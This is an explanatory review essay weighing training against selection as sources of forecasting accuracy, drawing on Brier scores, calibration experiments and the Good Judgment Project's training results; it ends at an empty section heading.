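# Does forecasting accuracy come mainly from training forecasters or from selecting them?

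## What the question means and how it can be tested

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgement to estimate the probabilities of future events, usually where there is too little history for a statistical model. Intelligence agencies do it when they estimate how likely a coup is, and companies do it when they estimate whether a new product will sell. Some people are better at it than others. An organisation that wants accurate forecasts can train its people to forecast, or it can identify those who already forecast well and rely on them.

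Training covers instruction (such as lessons on base rates or overconfidence), practice on real questions, and feedback on how the forecasts turned out. Selection means choosing people by their past record or by a test, such as a reasoning test or a quiz on world politics. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to find good forecasters, uses "talent" to mean skill that a person has shown consistently, rather than an inborn gift. People chosen by selection may therefore owe their skill to earlier training, such as a course they took five years ago.

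There are arguments for both selecting and training forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), a study of methods for collecting and combining forecasts, advises managers to identify and use small, select crowds. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that a training module of about 45 minutes improved accuracy over a forecasting season of eight to ten months.

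Forecasts can also improve for reasons other than training or selection, and these gains are easily credited to the wrong cause. People who work in teams share news and criticise each other's reasoning. People who care more spend longer on each question. Some revise their forecasts as events unfold (updating) instead of answering only once. An organiser can also average many forecasts into one, which helps even if no individual has improved. A course can make people more diligent, and a group of top scorers may also be a well-run team, so a raw improvement in accuracy is not enough to identify the cause.

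### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a person gave each possible outcome and what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 either way. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that 743 forecasters averaged 0.30 over two years of geopolitical questions. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

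Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who correctly believes an event has a 90% chance, and says so, can expect to score 0.02 nine times in ten and 1.62 the tenth time, which averages 0.18. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 80% would each give a worse expected score of 0.20.

Squared error also explains why averaging forecasts works. Suppose one person gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 40%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.08 and 0.72, for a mean of 0.40, but the average of their forecasts (60%) scores 0.32. Averaging improved on their mean score without training either person or selecting the better forecaster.

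Updating also affects a forecaster's score. The Good Judgment Project, the university group that won a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011, scored its forecasters for each day that a question stayed open and averaged over the days. Suppose two people both start at 60% on a question that stays open for 100 days and ends in "yes". One never changes the forecast and scores 0.32. The other moves to 95% at the halfway point, when the news makes the outcome fairly plain, and improves their average score to about 0.16. Their first forecasts were equally good, so the difference in their scores comes from the second person following the news and updating.

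A Brier score equals variability plus calibration error minus resolution. Variability depends only on how often the events occur, so the other two components measure the forecaster's skill. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not.

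A hypothetical example shows the difference. Of 100 yes-or-no questions, 30 end in "yes", which fixes variability at 0.42. One of three forecasters knows only the base rate. The other two can both identify a group of 40 questions of which 24 end in "yes", leaving 60 of which only 6 do.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 30% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
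| Sorts the questions, and is calibrated | 60% on the 40, 10% on the 60 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Sorts the questions, and is overconfident | 80% on the 40, 0% on the 60 | 0.044 | 0.12 | 0.344 |

A lesson on overconfidence could bring the third forecaster down to 0.30, but it wouldn't help the first, who is already perfectly calibrated and needs to know more about the world. In real data, the best forecasters seem to stand out in resolution. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared each component on one set of questions with overall accuracy on another, and found a correlation of 0.57 for resolution and 0.36 for calibration (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Most forecasters in their data were already fairly well calibrated.

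Raw Brier scores are misleading when people choose their own questions, as they do in most tournaments, because someone who answers only easy questions will look highly skilled. Researchers can correct for this by standardising the scores. They take a person's score on a question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered it, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative result means the person did better than average. A score of 0.05 on an easy question with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10 becomes −0.5, as does a score of 0.45 on a hard question with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

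The formula in Atanasov and Himmelstein compares people with others in the same experimental condition. This suits a search for talent, since nobody scores well just because they were placed in a favourable condition. It would not work for measuring the effect of training, because comparing trained people only with other trained people cancels the benefit they share. A training study has to standardise scores across trained and untrained people together.

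### Luck or skill

Selection presupposes that some people are lastingly better at forecasting than others. For a while, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* gave good reason to doubt this. It reported on almost 20 years of predictions by people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to Collins's summary of the same title, each expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, while the Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361. Most of the gap is probably because the larger figure counts the three ratings for each question separately.

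The experts did badly. According to the chapter-by-chapter review by LeCompte, they barely beat random guessing and did no better than well-read professionals from other fields, although they did beat undergraduates. They expected too much change. Formal statistical models beat them by a wide margin, and in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* Collins adds that even crude rules extending the recent past into the future did better. (He also passes on the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock is harder on the experts than they deserve.)

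But the study was a poor test of how good people can get. As Tetlock and colleagues later pointed out, it had no competition and no public winners, and Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity to get them to take part. Some individuals can also be reliably better than chance even if the average is near chance, and the same data suggest that some were. Atanasov and Himmelstein list two correlations from Tetlock's book: 0.53 between an expert's calibration on short-range and long-range questions, and 0.39 between calibration inside and outside the expert's specialty. Luck alone would have produced correlations close to zero.

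Sceptics held that the world is so unpredictable that a forecast is correct only when events happen to match the forecaster's preconceptions. When the Good Judgment Project informally asked experts how its top scorers would do in future, some thought they had been lucky and would fall back to the average. Others thought they would keep doing well, given their past performance and high intelligence.

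The dispute turns on reliability, meaning how far a score reflects a lasting difference between people and how far it reflects chance. One way to measure it is to score the same people twice on different questions and correlate the results. Published figures vary more than one would like:

- Atanasov and Himmelstein split each forecaster's questions at random into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74.
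- They also report 0.37 and 0.44 for leaderboard ranks from one Good Judgment Project season to the next.
- Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), drawing on Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65.

That figure is probably the highest because the random halves come from the same months, when a person's effort and working conditions were roughly constant. Having more questions also helps, because luck averages out. Mellers and colleagues found an internal consistency of 0.88 across questions for 743 people, who had answered about 121 questions each on average.

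These correlations determine how much of a forecaster's lead should last. If scores in consecutive years correlate at 0.65, the best guess for someone who is two standard deviations better than average this year is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 standard deviations better next year. The expected drop of 0.7 is regression to the mean. It occurs because people with very high scores were, on average, lucky as well as skilled, and the luck does not repeat. Individual scores will vary around 1.3, with about two-thirds between 0.5 and 2.1 if scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.37, the expected lead falls to roughly 0.7. Some regression is expected whenever luck affects scores, so skill should be judged by how much of the lead remains rather than by whether it shrinks.

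Regression to the mean can also make training look more effective than it is. If forecasters who scored two standard deviations below average take a course, then at the same correlation they will average 1.3 standard deviations below afterwards, even if the course had no effect.

### What each claim needs as evidence

To test the effect of training, the organiser can assign forecasters to the course at random, so that the trained and untrained groups differ only by chance in talent, motivation and past luck. Without random assignment, those who sign up for an optional course, or who stay to the end of a long study, may be keener people who would have done better anyway. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a tournament with optional training materials in which people who finished them beat those who did not by 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers who ran that analysis concluded that most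 of the difference was an effect of training and a smaller part came from better forecasters choosing to train. They needed experimental data to argue this, because the difference alone was consistent with either explanation.

Randomisation can show that a course helped, but not how. *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that training may work by getting people to take the job seriously, and notes that trained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project made more predictions per question. To check for this, the project's researchers added the timing and number of forecasts to their statistical model, and the effect of training remained. The project's untrained forecasters also had practice and feedback, since they answered dozens of questions and could see their own Brier scores. The experiment therefore measures what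 instruction adds to practice and feedback, but not the effect of practice itself.

A test of selection must pick people on one set of questions and score them on another, because scoring them on the questions used to pick them counts luck as skill. Mellers and colleagues did this in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. After 25 questions had closed, of which people had attempted about 15 on average, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. They then followed both groups through the remaining questions, up to the 199th. The gap between the groups averaged 0.54 on the standardised scale and lasted the whole two years.

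This is strong evidence that early scores carry information, but weaker evidence about personal skill. Some participants had received training and some worked in teams, both of which improved accuracy, so the best hundred probably included a disproportionate number of people in favourable conditions. A test of selection alone would require the chosen people to keep working under the same conditions as everyone else. The Good Judgment Project instead put its superforecasters, the top 2% of a season, into elite teams together, so their later scores combine the effect of being selected with the effect of having new teammates.

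### What "mainly" can mean

Whether accuracy comes "mainly" from training or from selection depends on what one is adding up, and there are at least three candidates.

One is the average gain, meaning how much forecasts improve when the organisation trains or selects its forecasters. For training, this is the difference between randomly assigned groups. For selection, it depends on how choosy the organisation can be. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of a large pool are about 2.4 standard deviations better than average in the year they are picked. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, they should be about 1.6 better the year after. Keeping the top half gives an expected lead of only 0.5. A ministry that can draw on thousands of volunteers can therefore expect to gain more from selection than a firm with a dozen analysts, even if the people in both are alike.

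In rough figures for the average gain, Tetlock and colleagues credit about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teamwork or prediction markets, and a further 35% to better statistical methods of combining forecasts. The matching figures for recruitment and training are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. The recruitment figure is a share of the project's advantage over rival research programmes, while the training figure compares trained with untrained people inside the project. The recruitment figure also leaves out the superforecasters, whom the paper treats separately.

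"Mainly" can also refer to the share of the differences in accuracy between people that a factor explains, which is the square of its correlation with accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between training and accuracy, so training explained about 3% of the differences. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10%, and how often people updated their forecasts explained 24%. But this measure can understate the benefit of training. If half the people took the course, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between trained and untrained people, which many organisations would be happy to get from 45 minutes of training. If everybody takes the course, training explains none of the differences, however much it improves accuracy.

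The updating figure supports neither side of the argument, because people may update frequently out of temperament or because teammates keep urging them to. The 10% for traits does not limit how much selection could contribute, because it covers only what those particular tests can detect. A forecasting record can also reflect lasting differences that none of the tests measured.

Training and selection can also be compared by gain per unit of cost. Giving a short training module to one more person is cheap, but selecting people by their forecasting record is expensive. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the full procedure as starting with thousands of forecasters, asking them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then taking the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project began its first year with 2,246 participants and paid $150 to each who answered enough questions. If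 nine in ten qualified for the payment, the project spent about $300,000, or $5,000 for each of the 60 people it picked. This somewhat overstates the cost of selection, because the project wanted all those forecasts anyway. When questions take ten years to resolve, an organisation can't use this procedure, whatever its budget, and has to rely on tests, training, or people's records on other subjects.

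## Calibration training in laboratories and workplaces

Psychologists were training people to judge probabilities decades before the Good Judgment Project. Their experiments mostly tried to improve calibration and mostly used general-knowledge quizzes. A participant might have to say whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, then give the probability that the answer is right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain). The experimenter already knows the answers, so participants can find out how they did within minutes, whereas a forecaster may have to wait months.

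A simple measure of overconfidence on such a quiz is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 70% right is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

### What one round of feedback can do

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 training sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, they gave each participant a graph of their calibration and several scores, and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

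The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not say why. This finding slightly favours selection, since a short test might find such people without any training.

A follow-up gives some idea of how long the benefit lasts. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave a 500-question test to 16 of the 24 people they had trained. Six had finished the 11-session course a year earlier, and ten the three-session course three to six months earlier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also gave the test to 13 untrained people recruited through a job listing and to eight "experts" (themselves included) who knew the research on calibration. Two people misread some of the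 instructions, which left 15 trained and 12 untrained participants.

| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Answers given as certain | Correct when certain | Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +5.7 | 22.4% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | −2.9 | 9.6% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Calibration experts | −6.8 | 7.7% | 97% | 0.60 |

The trained group had about half the calibration error of the untrained group, which suggests the training had a lasting effect. But a third of the trainees did not come back, and the untrained group came from a different source, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

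Training made people less confident overall, but the last column of the table shows that it did not make them better at telling which answers were likely to be right. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, so someone perfectly sensitive to the difference would have been about 23 points more confident on the easy questions. The trained group's confidence rose by only about 30% of that amount, no better than the untrained group's. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that the trained group might have been lucky, because the new test was about as hard as the quizzes they had trained on. On an easier test, the same habits would have made them clearly underconfident.

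### Feedback on calibration and knowledge of the subject

Later experiments compared different kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives people the correct answers. Performance feedback summarises their record over many answers, for example by showing that they were right 70% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. Environmental feedback teaches them about the subject itself, for example by telling a doctor that a high fever is a sign of pneumonia.

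Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions, with feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback helped, and as in the quiz experiments the improvement came in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback did very little, and resolution feedback was hardly more useful. This makes sense, because forecasters who learn that their 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time know roughly how to adjust them. Learning that they are bad at telling winners from losers doesn't help them work out which team will win.

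If resolution depends on knowledge, teaching people about the subject should improve it. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested this with 84 psychology students who knew little about art history. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Stone and Opel then randomly assigned them to three groups. Each student in the feedback group received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. The lecture group had a 30-minute art history lesson and a practice quiz. The control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged another 100 slides.

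These are the results before and after training for the harder half of the slides. The resolution values are multiplied by two to match the 0-to-2 Brier scale used earlier.

| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Resolution | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.096 → 0.078 | 56% → 58% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.108 → 0.184 | 57% → 71% |
| Control | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.109 → 0.112 | 58% → 60% |

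Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence and the lecture greatly improved resolution, but neither improved both. On the easier slides, the lecture raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11, because the students' confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel think this was a reasonable mistake, since the students knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much.

The lecture improved overall accuracy more than feedback did. On the hard slides, the lecture group's Brier score improved from 0.57 to 0.47, while the control group's went from 0.57 to 0.55. The feedback group also improved, but not clearly more than the control group did.

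This matters for the choice between training and selection because the best forecasters seem to stand out more in resolution than in calibration. Calibration feedback is quick and works on any subject, but good and mediocre forecasters differ less in the skill it improves. Teaching improves resolution, but only in the subject taught. The students were also complete beginners, who have the most to gain from half an hour of teaching. An organisation that forecasts on dozens of subjects can't hold a lecture on each one, so it may do better to find people who read up on new subjects without being told to.

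*Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995) reports an experiment in which every kind of feedback tested improved calibration. Performance feedback also improved forecasting skill, as did outcome feedback when participants saw it in the same format as their forecasts.

### Why warnings about bias are not enough

Calibration feedback is one of four broad ways to reduce bias in people's judgement. Take the habit of ignoring base rates:

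- Instruction explains the error, for example that people forget to ask how often events of this kind happen.
- A procedure gives people a step to follow, such as looking up the base rate first and adjusting from there.
- Feedback shows people how their own judgements turned out and lets them try again.
- A change of format presents the problem in a way that makes the error less likely, such as "30 people in 1,000" instead of "3%".

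Instruction is the cheapest of these and seems to be the least effective. People can accept that humans are overconfident without noticing it in their current judgement. A procedure avoids this problem because people carry out its steps whether or not they feel biased. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly say that people easily come up with reasons for the explanation they favour. They can also give reasons against it, but usually do so only when required to.

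People who are only warned about overconfidence also don't learn how far to adjust. The eight calibration experts in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up had all read that people are overconfident, and every one of them was underconfident. On average, they were no better calibrated than people who had never heard of the subject. Years earlier, 19 employees of a similar research institute, who knew nothing about calibration, had been severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the experts had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. Personal feedback would have shown them when they had adjusted enough.

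A very short lesson can help when almost everyone errs in the same direction. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 probability judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. About 96% of them would have done better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. In an experiment, two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. With this many judgements, even a small effect can be statistically significant, but a small improvement may still be worth two minutes of training. Self-selection is unlikely to explain the officials' overconfidence, because the colleges ran the survey as part of their core teaching and over 90% of most classes took part.

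### A course for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have long taught analysts techniques for improving their judgement, such as the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and compare the evidence against each. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, noted that agencies recommended such methods although nobody had rigorously tested them.

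A Canadian intelligence organisation asked for a test of a calibration course it used, which the firm Hubbard Decision Research sells. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) examined 70 Canadian analysts before and after the course. The course takes three to four hours online and combines instruction, procedures and feedback, including six practice tests.

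The course teaches two main procedures. In the equivalent bet test, an analyst who is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives an 80% chance of winning $1,000. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure. In the second procedure, a premortem, analysts assume that their answer is wrong, explain how that could have happened, and then revise the answer.

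Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts on the populations of large cities. For 20 cities, the analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true population. They also answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, and said how confident they were. The questions after the course were different but about equally difficult.

After the course, the average gap between the analysts' confidence and their accuracy fell from 33 points to 19. All of the improvement came from the population ranges, where the analysts had been badly overconfident. Averaged over both tests, their 90% ranges contained the right number only about 56% of the time. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts had been underconfident from the start, and the course made them more underconfident.

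Kelly and Mandel argue that the course lowered analysts' confidence across the board instead of teaching them to judge how much they knew. If the analysts had acquired a general skill, those who improved most on one kind of question should have tended to improve on the other, but the correlation between the two was close to zero. The course content also supports this explanation, since it covers overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and people doing a premortem look only for reasons to be less sure. Similarly, the trained group in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up became less confident but no better at telling which questions were easy.

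The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could have come from practice with the questions. But practice alone would not obviously make people worse on the true-or-false questions.

Whether such a course helps therefore depends on whether people start out overconfident or underconfident, and quizzes may not show which way analysts err at work. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that they were systematically underconfident. Analysts may hedge in official reports because they expect blame if they are wrong, a worry they don't have when guessing the population of Toronto. A course that lowers confidence could make such a unit's forecasts worse. Before buying one, an organisation should score some of its own past forecasts. This would also give its staff a kind of feedback that participants in every class Friedman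 surveyed said was new to them.

### From quizzes to real forecasts

Friedman found similar biases whether officials judged present facts or future events. This makes it reasonable to study overconfidence with quizzes, but it doesn't show that training on quizzes improves forecasts. The football and stock-price experiments are more direct evidence, as is a tournament described in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. However, Kelly and Mandel list a 2023 study of forecasts about cancer trials as an exception to the usual finding that performance feedback improves calibration.

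Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated the effect by matching. They sorted people into groups with similar measured characteristics, then compared those with different training within each group. Matching can correct for a difference in football knowledge, for example, if the researchers measured it, but not for unmeasured differences, such as how much people care about doing well.

Offering an optional course at random can separate the effect of training from differences between the people who take it and those who don't. Suppose an organiser offers a course to 500 of 1,000 forecasters, chosen at random, and 250 finish it while the other 250 ignore the offer. If the 500 with the offer do better than the 500 without it by 0.15 standard deviations on average, the course must have improved the scores of the 250 who finished by about 0.30, because only they can have produced the difference.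 Suppose also that those 250 beat the 250 who ignored the offer by 0.42, the gap that Atanasov and Himmelstein report for a tournament with optional training. The course then accounts for 0.30 of the gap, and the remaining 0.12 reflects who chose to take it. The figures other than 0.42 are invented, but the method works for any optional course, provided that the offer itself doesn't change how people forecast.

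Even the experiments with real events used questions that resolve quickly, such as who will win a football game. A question about a peace treaty may stay open for months, during which a forecaster has to follow the news and decide when to revise. Quizzes give no practice in this skill, although how often people updated their forecasts was among the best predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

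There is also little evidence on how long the benefits of training last. Stone and Opel trained and tested their students in the same two-hour session, and half of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested people up to a year after training, but only six had waited that long, and the test was another quiz.

Calibration feedback is hard to provide when questions take a long time to resolve. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants answered 200 questions before their first round of feedback, which produced nearly all of their improvement. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project averaged about 121 questions in two years, and at that rate they would need more than three years to answer 200.

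## The Good Judgment Project's one-hour training experiment

The Good Judgment Project tested training in a forecasting tournament, where people give probabilities for many future events and receive a score once the outcomes are known. The questions were about world politics and stayed open for just over three months on average. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament in four seasons between September 2011 and May 2015. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts each day.

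Each season had 100 to 150 questions that the agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Forecasters chose which questions to answer. The project recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Forecasters needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting.

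In year 1, the project randomly assigned people to "scenario" training, "probability" training or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market, where participants bet on outcomes. Researchers can therefore compare trained and untrained people who worked in the same way. Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years, including the teams. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) examined people who worked alone, across all four years.

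Most returning forecasters stayed in the same condition. But the project moved the top 2% from each condition into elite teams, and in year 2 it randomly reassigned people with scenario training to either probability training or no training. Some forecasters in the year 2 no-training group had therefore received scenario training the year before. As Mellers and colleagues point out, this made it harder to detect an effect of training.

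### From CHAMP to CHAMPS KNOW

The year 1 modules took about 45 minutes each, and later versions were meant to take no more than an hour. Scenario training taught people to question their assumptions and to imagine best and worst cases, much like the training intelligence analysts already received. Probability training taught five principles with the acronym CHAMP. According to Chang and colleagues, the project merged the two modules in year 2 but kept CHAMP as the structure. In year 3 it revised several of the principles after observing its best forecasters, and added four about politics.

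| Letter | CHAMP (years 1 and 2) | CHAMPS KNOW (years 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Average several opinions | Adjust forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortems on past forecasts |
| S | | Select the right questions (year 3) or the right amount of effort for each question (year 4) |
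| K | | Know the powerful players and what they want |
| N | | Norms and procedures of institutions |
| O | | Other perspectives |
| W | | Wildcards, such as accidents |

The full text of the year 2 course appears in the supplement to the study by Moore, Swift and colleagues, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Its main example of a comparison class (a set of similar past cases, also called a reference class) is whether the House of Saud would still rule Saudi Arabia on 1 March 2013. Someone who knows nothing about the country might be tempted to answer 50%. The course instead works through these steps:

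1. Find a comparison class. The family had ruled for 80 years, and the course supposes that 90% of autocratic regimes that have lasted over 50 years survive another year.
2. Consider what is special about this case. The king was ill, and successions can be dangerous for autocracies. Suppose he has a 25% chance of dying before the deadline.
3. Estimate the risk in each case. Suppose the regime has a 20% chance of collapsing if he dies and a 10% chance if he lives.
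4. Combine them. The overall risk of collapse is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%, so the forecast is 87.5%.

The family stayed in power. A forecast of 87.5% held throughout would have scored about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. Most of the improvement came from looking up a base rate, and the king's illness made little difference to the answer.

The 90% was a teaching figure and probably too low, since a regime with a 10% risk of collapse every year would have about one chance in 4,600 of lasting 80 years. The choice of comparison class also strongly affects the result. Chang and colleagues apply the same method to the 2003 claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons at the time, 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and in the Middle East the figure was 17%, all far below the near-certainty that policymakers took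 from the intelligence. But Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a comparison class of countries with a similar history would have given a higher base rate.

Trainees also learned to lower their forecasts as time runs out for an event to happen. In year 1, this usually sensible rule had failed badly on a question about whether a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and went lower as months passed without a deadly clash. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The year 2 course used this case to teach trainees to make an exception and be careful with extreme forecasts when one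 low-ranking person could decide the outcome on impulse.

For the remaining principles, trainees practised averaging estimates from experts and statistical models, and answered questions about their own habits, such as whether they give higher probabilities to events they hope for. They then took a 30-item general-knowledge quiz, rated their confidence in each answer, and received scores for calibration and resolution. The feedback resembled the calibration feedback in laboratory experiments, but was based on far fewer questions.

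The experiment measures the effect of a short lesson with some later reinforcement, so "one-hour training" somewhat understates what people received. The designers warned trainees that such lessons often don't stick, and promised to send reminders and tips during the season. Trainees could also go back to the module whenever they wanted.

### Results over four seasons

Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones every year. The table gives Chang and colleagues' average standardised scores for people who worked alone, with the number of people in brackets. The last column shows how much lower (better) the trained group's ordinary Brier score was.

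| Season | Untrained | Trained | Gap | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability training | +0.07 (152) | −0.05 (119) | 0.12 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario training | +0.07 (152) | −0.06 (113) | 0.13 | 11% |
| Year 2 | +0.05 (194) | −0.10 (205) | 0.15 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.00 (116) | −0.09 (97) | 0.09 | 6% |
| Year 4 | −0.01 (131) | −0.08 (102) | 0.07 | 7% |

The paper's text swaps the two groups in year 4, which makes the untrained forecasters look better. The summary table must be correct, because the paper reports 119 newcomers among the untrained that year, while the text's version would put only 102 people in that group. The abstract also gives the range of improvement as 6 to 11%, omitting the 12% in year 2.

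Scores varied little between people, with a standard deviation of only about 0.25, because each person's score is an average over many questions. The gaps between trained and untrained forecasters are therefore between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations, which means that the average trained forecaster did better than roughly 61% to 73% of untrained ones.

Training would probably help less in an organisation whose forecasters work in teams. In year 2, Mellers and colleagues found that untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, whether trained or in a team. Team members may learn from each other some of the habits that training teaches. In year 1, probability training did slightly better than scenario training across all the ways of working combined, but this difference did not appear among people who worked alone.

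Training improved both calibration and resolution in each of the first two years, though the statistical evidence was much stronger for resolution. Feedback in laboratory studies had mostly improved calibration alone. The course probably did more because it taught people how to find useful information, such as base rates, on any subject. Someone who looks up how often coups succeed can separate likely events from unlikely ones better than someone who has only learned to be less confident.

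Trained forecasters were still somewhat overconfident. Overconfidence was worst when people said they were certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the final fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating.

The benefit of training was smaller in years 3 and 4, after the project had expanded the course. The fall from 0.15 in year 2 to 0.07 in year 4 is at the edge of what chance alone would produce. The participants also changed in year 3, when the project took in forecasters from rival research teams, who may already have known some of the material. Among that year's newcomers, the trained group was only 3% more accurate than the untrained group. Nobody compared the old and new courses directly, so there is no good evidence that the additions helped.

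### Which principles went with accuracy

In year 4, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used when explaining a forecast. Chang and colleagues matched 6,714 explanations with the Brier scores of the accompanying forecasts:

| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
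| Select | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the powerful players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust forecasts | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and procedures | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortems | 88 | 1.04 |
| No principle | 2,087 | 0.37 |

When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten principles together, only "comparison classes" was associated with significantly better accuracy, while "post-mortems" and "other perspectives" were associated with worse accuracy. The researchers then excluded those last two and compared the remaining probability principles (CHAMPS) with the remaining political ones (KNOW). Only the probability principles were associated with better forecasts.

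Chang and colleagues note that people usually do a post-mortem after a forecast has gone wrong, so the poor result for post-mortems doesn't show that they make people worse at forecasting. The good result for comparison classes may also be misleading. People can cite a base rate when a question has an obvious one, such as whether a long-serving president will still be in office in three months, and these questions tend to be easy.

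The paper describes its scores as standardised, which would correct for this, but the averages are all well above zero, including the control group's 0.49, so they look like ordinary Brier scores. If they are, easy questions could account for much of the difference. Explanations that cited at least one principle averaged 0.42, slightly worse than those that cited none.

### Practice and ability

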